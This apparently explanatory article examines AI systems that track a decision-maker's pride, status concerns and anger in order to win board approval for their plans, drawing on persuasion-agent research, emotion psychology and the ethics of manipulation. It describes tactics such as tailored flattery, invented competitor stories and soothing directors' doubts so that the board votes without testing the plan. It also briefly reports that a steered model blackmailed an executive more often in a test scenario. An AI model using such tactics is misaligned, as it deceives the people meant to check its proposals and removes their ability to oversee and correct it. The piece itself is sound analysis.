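# AI systems that model pride, status and anger to persuade decision-makers: manipulation, consent and safeguards

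## Why an AI system would model a decision-maker's emotions

Some AI systems propose budgets, purchases or reorganisations that need the approval of a decision-maker, such as a manager, a board member or an official. Designers may therefore equip such a system to estimate what that person feels and to word its case accordingly. The system keeps this estimate in an emotion model, a record of what the person feels, how strongly and about what. The feelings and social motives it tracks, such as pride, concern for status and anger, are called emotional drivers because they move a person towards or away from a choice. Research on these systems draws on dialogue engineering, the psychology of judgement and the philosophy of manipulation, but very little of it deals with managers or boards.

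The 2025 blog post *Primal Emotions and AGI* gives a simple example (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of human intellectual ability). A machine presents a plan to a six-person oversight board with experience in running a corporation, finance and operations. The plan can pass with one dissenting vote, unless that vote is the chairman's. The machine calculates that the plan would benefit everyone, but the board rejects it 4–2. Members call it too radical. They expect that the workers, who have a representative on the board, will never accept it because it would lay off some of them and retrain the rest. They also note that the investment is large and that the company may leave this line of business before it pays off.

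One post openly describes a machine designed to get plans accepted, though it is a minor source and offers no data. The writer complains that many people treat acceptance as someone else's problem, when "the idea is the easy part". To get a plan accepted, the writer argues, the machine has to understand why people behave as they do, which requires understanding their emotions. The post covers fear, anger and hatred, and sketches a scheme for grading them by strength. It leaves out pride and status, which seem at least as likely to matter in a boardroom.

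The voting rule makes estimates of individual voters useful. After a 4–2 defeat, the machine has to win over three of the four opponents and end up with the chairman's support, so it can ignore the most stubborn opponent other than the chairman. Yet the recorded objections are all reasons, at least on their face. A system told that its plan is "too radical" can change the plan, or it can treat the remark as a sign of fear and target the fear.

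### Estimate, choose, revise

The design is a loop of three steps. The system estimates the person's emotional state from what they have said and done, chooses a message to suit it, and revises the estimate after the reply. Suppose the finance member repeats that the payoff is uncertain. The system might record a moderate fear of being blamed for a loss, and respond by explaining how the board could stop the project early. If the member then asks what stopping would cost, the system lowers its estimate of fear. If the member snaps that the system has missed the point, the system raises its estimate of anger and drops that approach.

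Engineers have built this loop, though mostly with beliefs and desires instead of emotions. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works turn by turn, using only the conversation so far. It infers the listener's intention, then infers desire from intention, and belief from both. It uses all three to choose its next persuasive strategy. Desire is scored −1 for a negative attitude to the goal, 0 for hesitation and 1 for a positive attitude. A turn succeeds if the listener's desire has shifted towards the goal by the next turn, so a board member who went from −1 to 0 would count as a success, whatever the reason for the change. The annotators who labelled the dialogues treated each objection as open until later talk addressed or mitigated it, which a soothing answer might do as well as a good one.

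*MA2P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which one component picks out cues to the listener's beliefs and desires, a second turns them into a strategy, and a third writes the message. A memory carries the results into the next turn. The strategies derive from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, such as authority and social proof (people's tendency to follow what others do). The program counts each strategy's successes in each subject area and, at the start of the next conversation, picks the strategy with the highest count.

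Over 525 test scenarios, this machinery raised the success rate of the language model GPT-4o-mini from 45% to 79%. GPT-4o-mini also played the listener and judged success, so the result is weak evidence of how a finance director would respond. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, success rose by 20 percentage points while scores for logic and helpfulness fell slightly, which suggests that a system can win more agreement without arguing better. Neither prototype estimates emotion as such, but *PerSo* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence in persuasion, requires the model to pick out the listener's emotion, belief and intent from options that include plausible wrong answers.

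### What anger, pride and status do to judgement

An emotion model is worth building only if emotions shift decisions in ways that a designer can predict. In the best-known account of how anger does this, the appraisal-tendency framework, psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner propose that each emotion brings a characteristic way of interpreting events, which carries over to later judgements, even unrelated ones. Anger brings certainty about what happened, a belief that somebody else is to blame and a sense that one can still do something about it, while fear brings uncertainty and a sense of lacking control. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and made cautious choices, while angry people made riskier choices and gave optimistic estimates, closer to those of happy people.

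Only part of this has held up well. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the original experiments with 780 Americans online. Their results supported the framework on optimism about risk in general, but not on the preference for risky options. Meta-analyses are mixed too. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), which covers 28 experiments, reports effects that differ by emotion and partly match the framework. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023), which combines 114 effects from 26 articles, reports an average effect of zero for anger.

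*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 7,000 participants. Film clips strongly changed their feelings but had no effect on their risk-taking, although the only clips that aroused anger also aroused sadness and disgust. Lerner's later work also narrows the claim. In a game where players earn money by inflating a virtual balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts, anger led to bolder bets mainly among men, she told the Harvard Gazette in *In touch with our emotions, finally* (2025). She added that she and her co-researcher had designed the game to reward risk.

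A designer who expected an angry board to gamble would therefore be relying on weak evidence. Most of these experiments also study incidental emotion, a feeling left over from something unrelated, such as a film. A board member is more likely to be angry about the plan or the AI system, and the extra certainty that comes with anger could just as easily strengthen their opposition to the plan.

For a system that chooses words, anger's effect on how people weigh arguments may matter more. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) reviews experiments in which angry people paid less attention to the quality of an argument and more to superficial cues, such as characteristics of the speaker. In one experiment, by David DeSteno and colleagues, participants read an appeal for a higher city sales tax. Angry readers found a warning about traffic delays more convincing than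 one about the suffering of infants with special needs, while sad readers showed the opposite pattern. This evidence suggests that a system that detected anger in the workforce representative could be more persuasive with an infuriating argument than with its best one, though none of these experiments used messages from an AI.

Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins distinguished two forms of pride by asking people which words they connect with pride and what they feel when they are proud. Authentic pride is a feeling of accomplishment and confidence, while hubristic pride is a feeling of arrogance and conceit. *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023) reviews that work and later research. People who credit a success to effort ("I won because I practiced") are more likely to feel authentic pride, and people who credit it to ability ("I won because I'm great") are more likely to feel hubristic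 pride, though one set of studies failed to reproduce that difference. The machine can use praise to appeal to either form. It might remind the operations member of the work she put into the company's last big change, or tell her that only someone with her instincts could see the merit of the new plan.

It is doubtful whether either kind of praise would make her easier to persuade. *Emotions in advice taking* (2014) reports five experiments on emotions such as pride, gratitude, anger and shame. An emotion's effect on advice taking depended jointly on whether it was positive or negative and whether it was directed at oneself or another person. *The conditions for sharing help in your organisation*, a blog summary of what appear to be the same experiments, reports that people took advice more willingly when they felt ashamed than when they felt proud, and more willingly when they felt grateful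 than when they felt angry. If the summary is right, flattery could backfire, because a person pleased with her own judgement may see less need for the AI system's advice.

Concern for status is a lasting motive, whereas anger and pride come and go. In *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others, and distinguish it from power, financial success and belonging. They reviewed the literature and found the motive across cultures, ages and personalities, along with strong reactions to threats to status. An emotion model would have to store this concern as a standing fact about the person rather than estimate it again after every reply, as it would a mood.

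A good idea can itself threaten people inside an organisation. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) compared how people react to ideas from rivals in their own organisation and from rivals at a competitor. People expected to lose more status by using the internal rival's idea, and valued it less for that reason. The pattern weakened after self-affirmation, an exercise in which people recall something they value about themselves. Of the findings on these three drivers, this one is closest to the case of the six-person board. A machine that works inside the company and produces better plans than its managers may look like an internal rival, although the study covered only human rivals. The self-affirmation result also suggests the tactic of building up a board member's sense of worth before presenting the plan.

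### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Praising someone before making a request could be courtesy or manipulation, and the vocabulary for telling them apart comes from philosophy. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, instead locates manipulation mainly in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. The definitions below largely follow Akbulut and colleagues.

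| Term | Meaning | Example from the boardroom |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any attempt to change a belief or a choice by communication, without force | The machine sends the board a paper in favour of the plan |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject | It gives the finance member its cost model and shows what happens if the company leaves the business early |
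| Manipulation | Persuasion that gets round or degrades the person's reasoning | It hints to a member who worries about her standing that her colleagues find her timid |
| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | It reports that a competitor has adopted the same plan, when none has |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricting the person's options | It threatens to halt the payroll system unless the board approves |
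| Nudging | Changing how the options appear without removing any | It prints "approve" as the default on the voting form |

Philosophers dispute where manipulation begins, including which nudges count. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people commonly call manipulative. The tactic closest to how an emotion model would be used is inducing a feeling that makes a choice "seem more appropriate than it really is". Under that wording, an appeal to emotion is not manipulative merely because it is emotional. In the entry's example, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulation if what they prefer to do is seriously immoral. By the same reasoning, a machine that made the board afraid of a real and serious danger might be doing nothing wrong.

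Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in how a person is influenced, and by their definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm lies in the choice that results. If the AI system flatters the board into a plan that turns out well, the members have suffered process harm but not outcome harm.

### Judging on behalf of others

In the Stanford entry's running example, one person tries to change what another will do with her own life, whereas a board member makes decisions for other people. For Akbulut and colleagues, outcome harm depends on whether the change in belief or behaviour damages the target's own interests. That test works poorly for a board, because the members who approve the plan may keep their seats and fees while workers lose their jobs or shareholders lose their money. The members do lose the ability to stand behind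 their vote. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent, and a similar argument could be made about a board that consents on a company's behalf.

A decision-maker's doubt also helps to test a plan. Under the board's rule, two doubters are enough to stop a plan, and *Primal Emotions and AGI* concedes that they might be right to stop it. The machine is new to its work and may have quirks that it cannot detect. Another corporation may also be about to release technology that makes the plan obsolete, and a human director might well have heard about it first. If the machine finds and soothes the feeling behind each doubt, the board still votes, but without the doubts that would have tested the plan.

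de Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017) cite evidence that powerful people tend to disregard advice, which is an obstacle for an AI system with a sound plan. They found that people who saw their power as a responsibility took more advice than people who saw it as an opportunity. This held in a field study and an experiment with managers and other powerful professionals, and in another experiment that put participants in a powerful role. Reminding a board of its duties is among the most respectable appeals an AI system could make, but it may also leave members more open to the system's advice when that advice is bad.

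## How systems represent emotions and choose messages

The format in which an emotion model stores emotions limits the replies it can support. Suppose the finance member of the six-person board tells the system, "We have been through these numbers three times." The system could label the remark "anger", score it as unpleasant and fairly intense, record whom she blames for the wasted time, or represent it as a pattern of activity in a neural network.

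### Four formats

The simplest way to represent emotions is with named categories. Many systems use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six "basic emotions" (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), while GoEmotions, a widely used collection of labelled Reddit comments, has 27. Anyone can read and check a label such as "angry", but a single label doesn't show how strong the emotion is or whether it is mixed with others. Some engineers therefore have the system give each label a weight, such as 0.6 for anger and 0.4 for neutral. Because the weights must add up to 1, a director who is both very angry and very frightened cannot score high on both.

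Scales describe a feeling by its position on a few dimensions, usually valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. These two distinguish degrees of an emotion well, such as irritation and fury, but they distinguish kinds of emotion less well, because anger and fear are both unpleasant and agitated. Researchers often add dominance, a sense of being in control, which is high in anger and low in fear. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) uses all three as coordinates for a language model's internal state, and describes a way to push the model along each one and add the pushes together.

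Appraisals record how the person interprets the situation. The psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth described emotions using six appraisals: pleasantness, certainty, control, responsibility, attention and anticipated effort. The finance member's record might show that she is certain the machine is responsible for wasting her time and knows she can end the matter by voting no. Appraisals are more useful to a system than an emotion label because it can choose a reply to each one. They may also be correct. If the machine has wasted her time, it should present new figures rather than soften its tone.

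The remaining format uses activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can look for a direction, meaning a fixed weighting of those numbers, whose weighted sum rises when the text involves anger. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on activations reliably tell pairs of emotions apart, and that the geometry of these directions helps to show how uncertain a classification is. The second result could matter more for a persuasive system, which must detect when its reading of an emotion may be wrong.

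### Fine gradations

Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, asked more than 800 Americans how short videos from a library of 2,185 made them feel. Some participants chose from 34 emotion words, some answered in their own words, and some rated the clips on scales such as valence and arousal. The answers supported 27 distinct kinds of feeling, which emotion words captured better than the scales did. These categories blended into one another, with reports shading from anxiety into fear, then horror, then disgust, and many clips falling in between.

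An emotion model built on this result would keep the named emotions and allow for states between them. It would have little evidence about pride, which was among the 34 words offered but not among the 27 kinds of emotion that emerged, probably because watching a short clip gives people little reason to feel proud. The study also used people's reports of their own feelings, which are much easier to obtain than an outsider's judgment of those feelings.

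*Primal Emotions and AGI* proposes that a machine record the strength of each emotion, because anger can range from annoyance and irritation to rage and apoplexy. The post calls a bare "angry" "nowhere near good enough". The machine would add a strength to every emotion word that lacks one. "It made him angry" would become "it made him moderately angry", or something stronger if he also began smashing the furniture. "I hate Mondays" would be recorded as a weak form of hatred. People could ask to see these strengths, and the machine would change them when it learned more. The post does not specify whether the person described could also see them, though researchers have begun to test the effects of showing people what a system has inferred about them.

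Recording only one strength per word can hide uncertainty, although the writer wants the scheme to close "a huge hole of uncertainty". "Moderately angry" could describe a director who is certainly in that state or one who is probably just irritated but possibly furious, and the best message may differ between the two. A more useful record would store a probability for each strength, which would change when the director or a colleague offered a correction.

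### Emotion directions in Claude

The most detailed study of emotion directions, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), comes from the AI company Anthropic and examines Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over all the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave one "emotion vector" per word, including one for "proud".

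The emotion vectors were arranged much as psychologists would expect. Among 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position on the vectors' main axis had a correlation of 0.81 with pleasantness, and position on the second axis had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. Separate emotion categories and continuous scales, such as pleasantness and arousal, can therefore both describe the same network.

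Some vectors also responded to degree. When the researchers changed only the dose in a sentence about taking the painkiller Tylenol, the emotion scores moved as the dose became dangerous. In one version, the user reports feeling great after 8,000 milligrams and asks for more, and the "terrified" score rises. The score here reflects the danger of the situation, so a system that took it as a reading of the user's mood would wrongly conclude that the user was afraid.

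To check whether Claude separates the other speaker's emotion from its own, the team generated conversations in which a human and an AI assistant had different, randomly chosen emotions. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were almost at right angles to those for the other speaker's, so the model can represent both with little interference. Neither set is reserved for the user or for Claude, since the same directions appeared when the roles switched and when the researchers renamed the characters Person 1 and Person 2. The "other speaker" directions also seemed to include some information about how the current speaker might react.

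The researchers also found no lasting record of anyone's mood. They trained another classifier on conversations in which characters showed, hid or did not mention their feelings. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases where the character was hiding it and 39% where the character was discussing a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, and the team suspected that it had learned quirks of its training conversations. Claude can look back at earlier text to find how someone felt. A system meant to track a director's mood over a month of meetings would need to store its estimates separately, as the *MA2P* prototype does in its memory.

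It is unclear how much of this depends on anything deeper than vocabulary. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) classified stories by emotion using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. The method averages the vectors for all the words in a story and ignores their order. The stories came from an independent replication of Anthropic's procedure and covered 12 emotions. The method identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A story about grief uses the vocabulary of grief even if the word "grief" never appears, so successfully decoding an emotion is weak evidence that a model understands it.

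Barenholtz acknowledges that this method cannot test the sentences in which only a number changes. It also cannot test steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations and observe its behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector to an earlier version of the model, it blackmailed an executive more often in a test scenario, and adding "calm" made it do so less. Those experiments are better evidence that the vectors affect Claude's behaviour, but they do not measure whether it reads or persuades people any better. A system that relied on vocabulary to judge emotion would do badly with directors in particular, who may be furious and still say that they "have some concerns".

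### Steering how a model sounds

Steering can also change the emotion that a model expresses to someone else. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They used 64 short prompts to find where in the network a swap of activations did most to turn a flat reply into a supportive one, or a blunt reply into a polite one. They then shifted the activations at that point:

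new activation = old activation + α × (average for target examples − average for neutral examples)

For empathy, the target examples are supportive or emotionally open messages. The number α sets how strongly the model expresses the trait, so a designer can adjust warmth gradually, but the useful range is narrow. Raising α from 2 to 2.5 added very little emotional tone but increased perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, by 64%.

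Three annotators rated the empathetic replies on a five-point scale. Single replies from the steered model averaged 3.53, against 2.54 with no intervention and 2.20 when the researchers instructed the model to be empathetic. The advantage over instructions was statistically significant, but no difference was significant in longer conversations, although the samples were small. In simulated haggling over second-hand goods, steering made the model more polite, raising the share of messages with indirect requests from 24% to 37%, but the improvement in price grew only from 0.40% to 0.52%.

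The method adds warmth without checking whether it suits the conversation. In a casual chat about who was going sledding, the steered model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." A director would notice that such a reply was out of place. To avoid such replies, a system would have to assess the listener first and set α accordingly, which Chebrolu and colleagues do not attempt. They do warn that the same technique could be used to exploit people emotionally and build false rapport.

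A designer might also want to adjust emotional and logical force separately. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, found that a very small model represented highly assertive texts in two groups, one emotional and one logical. They studied only 25 such texts and did not test whether either kind persuades anyone.

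### Reading anger in a dispute

The best of these studies on reading people, *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* by Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, analysed 2,025 text conversations between strangers. One participant played a buyer who had received the wrong basketball jersey, and the other played the seller. The instructions gave each side a different version of the facts, and each could earn a bonus by meeting their goals. Emotion evidently mattered, since 19% of all the disputes ended without agreement, compared with 33% in the most frustrated quarter of conversations and 6% in the least frustrated.

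The researchers compared two models for labelling emotions in messages. T5, an older model trained on Twitter posts, gave each message one emotion label without using the rest of the conversation. GPT-4o received the earlier messages and some worked examples, and divided a weight of 1 among six emotions and "neutral". T5 labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy, while GPT-4o labelled it as anger. Averaged over a conversation, GPT-4o's anger scores correlated at 0.54 with the frustration participants reported afterwards, compared with 0.29 for T5.

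In some analyses, GPT-4o's emotion scores accounted for more than 40% of the variation in how participants felt about the outcome, compared with about 5% in earlier work on ordinary negotiation. This suggests emotion scores contain useful information when people are openly fighting, though boards are usually more restrained. The frustration measure combined both participants' reports of what the two sides had expressed, so it reflects how heated the exchange was more than what either person privately felt.

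Rakshit and colleagues also cite evidence that showing anger encourages compromise when people are making a deal but provokes retaliation when they are in a dispute. This is a reason not to attach one reply to each emotion, because even a system that read emotions perfectly would need to identify the situation before choosing a reply.

### From an emotion to a message

The simplest way to choose a message is to use a lookup table. *Agent-based persuasion model with concessions dependent on emotion and time beliefs* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes one for software agents that negotiate over price and quality. The table uses two appraisals, pleasantness and certainty, to connect six emotions to six strategies.

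| Agent's emotion | Pleasantness | Certainty | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Strongly negative | High | Threaten |
| Disappointment | Moderately negative | Medium | Complain of hardship |
| Anxiety | Mildly negative | Low | Explain the offer |
| Anticipation | Mildly positive | Low | Appeal to past or common practice |
| Gratification | Moderately positive | Medium | Compare the two offers |
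| Joy | Strongly positive | High | Promise a reward |

The emotion in the table is the agent's own simulated one. The agent computes its pleasantness by comparing the value of the other side's offer, U, with the value it expected, U′:

pleasantness = tanh(k × ln(U / U′))

The logarithm gives equal weight to equal percentage drops in the offer's value. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and k sets the agent's sensitivity. If k is 1 and an offer is worth 80 when the agent expected 100, pleasantness is about −0.22. Certainty is based on a rating of how much the agent trusts the other side. The agent estimates its opponent's emotion in a similar way and uses that estimate to decide how much to concede. It tends to concede less when it detects a threat and more when it detects a complaint.

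In simulated negotiations between coal buyers and sellers, with no human participants, adding emotion narrowed the gap between the two sides' gains by 28.55%. The table cannot simply be applied to the emotions of the person being persuaded, because the system would then threaten an angry director. Wu and colleagues treat the six rows as an approximation to a continuous scale, on which mild anger might produce a hint and intense anger an open confrontation. A graded emotion model would suit that scale better than a list of labels.

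A table also requires the system to already have the relevant facts about the other side. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested whether models would seek out this information. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to make a target choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target is a simple program with preferences for some effects and against others, and it has only partial information about what each proposal would do. The persuader has full information and cannot lie. To win, it must reveal two particular facts and withhold others, because a fully informed target would choose a different proposal.

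When the researchers showed the persuader what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games, while the 124 human participants won 22% of theirs. When they hid this information, so that the persuader had to ask for it, people won 29% and o1-preview did no better than chance. The model revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and seldom asked enough questions. In 20 further games, the researchers made it choose explicitly between asking and revealing at each turn, and it won 80%. A designer could therefore probably fix much of the problem by building a step for asking questions into the system's loop.

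However, a model may not need to understand its listener to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with OpenAI's later model o3. With the program as the target, o3 won 65% of games when it could see what the target knew and wanted, and 6% when it could not. The researchers then replaced the program with people.

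| Target, with knowledge and wants hidden | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% |
| People playing assigned preferences | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% |

Against people, o3 asked fewer than one question per game on average and revealed four or five facts. Part of the explanation is that people volunteer what they want, whereas the program waited for questions. People may also respond to rhetoric, or to the amount of information. But they were not simply fooled, since in the games with assigned preferences their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been on the same information, and were better 19% of the time.

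Knowing the person's preferences may still help a great deal. When o3 had survey answers from people playing with their own preferences, it won 94% of games, against 54% for human persuaders. The 94% figure rests on 18 games, and whether o3 did significantly better with the answers than without them depends on which games the researchers excluded. If the effect is real, a file on each director's priorities could help a system more than skill at drawing them out. Both models are well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at eliciting preferences. MindGames covers what people know and want, but does not require a persuader to judge how they feel.

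### What a better reading is worth

An invented example shows how much a system could gain by reading the strength of an emotion. A director is angry, and the system can either press its case or apologise first. The last two columns give the chance that she approves.

| Director's state | Probability | Press the case | Apologise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly irritated | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Furious | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

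A system that records only "angry" has to use the same message whether she is irritated or furious. Pressing wins approval 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 43.5% of the time, and apologising 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 38.5%, so the system presses. A system that measures the strength of her anger perfectly presses when she is irritated and apologises when she is furious, which wins approval 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 52.5% of the time.

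Suppose the system reads her state correctly with probability a, whichever state she is in, and always acts on the reading. Its chance of success is then 0.295 + 0.23a. At 80% accuracy, the chance is 47.9%, which achieves a little under half of the possible gain over pressing every time. Below about 61% accuracy, acting on the reading is worse than pressing every time.

The threshold depends on how much each mistake lowers the chance of approval. Apologising to a mildly irritated director lowers it by 0.2, while pressing a furious one lowers it by 0.3. An apology is the better choice only if the probability that she is furious exceeds 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. Before the system reads her emotion, that probability is 0.3. A reading of "furious" from a system with 61% accuracy raises it to just 0.4. A well-designed system would ignore less accurate readings, so its overall chance of approval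 would never fall below 43.5%.

The general formula is:

P(approval) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵣ q(r | s) × w(m(r), s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the person is in state s, and q(r | s) is the probability that the system reads r when the true state is s. m(r) is the message the system sends after reading r, and w is the probability that this message wins approval from a person in state s. The system chooses m to maximize the total.

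The formula has no term for whether the plan is good. If the plan in the example would lose the company £10 million, perfect reading raises the expected loss from £4.35 million to £5.25 million, because it raises the chance of approval from 43.5% to 52.5%. A designer could add a term for the plan's value, but the system would then depend on its own estimate of that value, which the board is supposed to check.

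The approval chances would also be hard to learn. A company would need about 480 proposals under each policy, more than any board sees, to distinguish a success rate of 52.5% from one of 43.5% with conventional statistical confidence. A system would have to use estimates based on other people, which might not fit this director.

### Faces, test scores and one real person

Companies already sell software that they say can infer emotion from faces and voices, but the links between these signals and feelings are weak. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on faces and found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary widely between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation, and a scowl often signals something other than an emotion,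 such as concentration.

In *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of six basic emotions. The full expected expression accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases, or 23% when they also counted partial expressions. The strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression correlated at only 0.30, so a system using a camera would struggle to judge how angry someone is. Voices are also limited as evidence of emotion. In *Facial and Vocal Expressions of Emotion* (2003), Russell, Bachorowski and Fernández-Dols concluded that the voice shows how aroused a speaker is more clearly than which emotion the speaker feels.

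Text gives a language model more information, and models do well on written tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies. That 81% should not be used in the formula as the accuracy of a reading, because a test question describes the relevant events, offers a short list of answers and has a key settled by experts or earlier test-takers. A director may hide her reasons, feel something that is not on the list, or be habitually curt with everyone.

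The jersey disputes give a slightly better idea of the accuracy to expect. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's anger score would put a conversation on the correct side of the midpoint for frustration about 68% of the time, compared with about 59% for T5, whose correlation was 0.29. Only GPT-4o would clear the 61% threshold in the invented example. The comparison is rough because those scores summarise whole conversations between people with reason to vent, whereas the system has to judge one guarded person in time to choose its next sentence.

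The system would also learn little from its mistakes, because it can observe how the director votes but not how she feels. In the example, an apology wins over a mildly irritated director 40% of the time and a furious one 35% of the time. If she approves after the apology, her approval gives the system almost no evidence about whether she was furious.

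## Where persuasion becomes manipulation: the arguments

A director may approve a plan because the evidence convinced her or because an AI system flattered her, but a system that learns from votes would count both approvals as successes. Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish these cases. They mostly agree about the extremes but disagree about flattery, which is one of the most obvious uses for an emotion model.

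Three messages to the six-person board bring out the disagreement. In each case the system wants approval for the same plan.

- The apology: The head of operations is angry that nobody consulted her. The system tells her that it has noticed, admits that it should have asked, and reopens the plan so that her objections can change it.
- The compliment: The system reminds the finance director that she foresaw last year's supply shortage before anyone else did. The remark is true, but the system chose it only because its emotion model records her as proud and predicts that praise will make her more likely to approve.
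- The lie: The system tells the board that a rival firm has adopted a similar plan and pulled ahead. No rival has done so. The system invented the story to make the directors fear for their standing in the industry.

Few people would object to the apology or defend the lie. The compliment is harder to judge because it contains no falsehood or threat and leaves the director free to vote no.

### Hidden influence

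*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. The lie qualifies, because the directors know that the system wants their approval but not that it made up the evidence. The compliment probably qualifies too, because the finance director does not know that the system picked it to suit an entry about her temperament. The apology does not qualify, since the head of operations can see what the system noticed and what it did in response.

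Defining manipulation as hidden influence explains why people feel used when they learn how someone steered them. It also separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, both of which usually happen in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, grants that hiddenness also helps explain how manipulation can be wrong without being coercion. When a person can see an influence, it is hard to say what was wrong with it if she goes along willingly, and it looks like coercion if she goes along unwillingly.

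Klenk nevertheless rejects the definition because some manipulation is obvious. He borrows the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of an employee who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink so that he will get a promotion instead of her. Guilt trips and nagging are also hard to miss. A defender of the definition could reply that a person who sees a temptation can weigh it like any other fact, so if she gives in, she has acted on a bad reason but still made her own decision.

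That reply has an awkward consequence. Klenk gives the example of a car seller who appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car. If the buyer sees through the tactic, then by this definition the seller did not manipulate him. Whether the seller is a manipulator would depend on the buyer's alertness or on luck, even though the seller acts the same way in either case. The definition also suggests that victims have a duty to be vigilant, and it could lead governments to train the public instead of restraining sellers. Defenders could count attempts to hide an influence as manipulation, but Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues require the attempt to succeed.

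It is also unclear how much must be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. The finance director may know that the system keeps an emotion model without knowing that it has marked her as proud. She may know even that and still not recognise that the compliment results from it. The definition depends on what she could easily find out, so it settles the case of the lie but leaves the compliment much less certain.

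### Faulty states of mind

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. Barnhill quotes the theory at length in a workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, and stresses that the ideals are the ones the influencer believes in. A person who spreads a falsehood in good faith is therefore not manipulating anyone.

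The lie fails this test because it creates a false belief and an unwarranted fear. The apology passes because the head of operations already has a good reason to be angry, and the system addresses that reason. When the system compliments the director, her belief about her record is true and her pride may be deserved, so any fault must lie in drawing her attention to past success that is irrelevant to the plan she is judging. If the plan relied on her forecast of demand, her record would be evidence that the forecast was sound, and the same words could be part of an honest argument.

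Barnhill thinks Noggle's theory is nearly right but too broad. One of her cases, which she labels fictional, closely resembles the compliment. In it, Vice President Dick Cheney plays on an insecure President George W. Bush's self-image by telling him he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions, and Bush adopts Cheney's policies. Barnhill calls this manipulation. In a companion case, the adviser Karl Rove tells Bush that decisions that look tough will help him win re-election. Bush adopts the same policies for a selfish reason, but Barnhill thinks Rove has merely given him advice.

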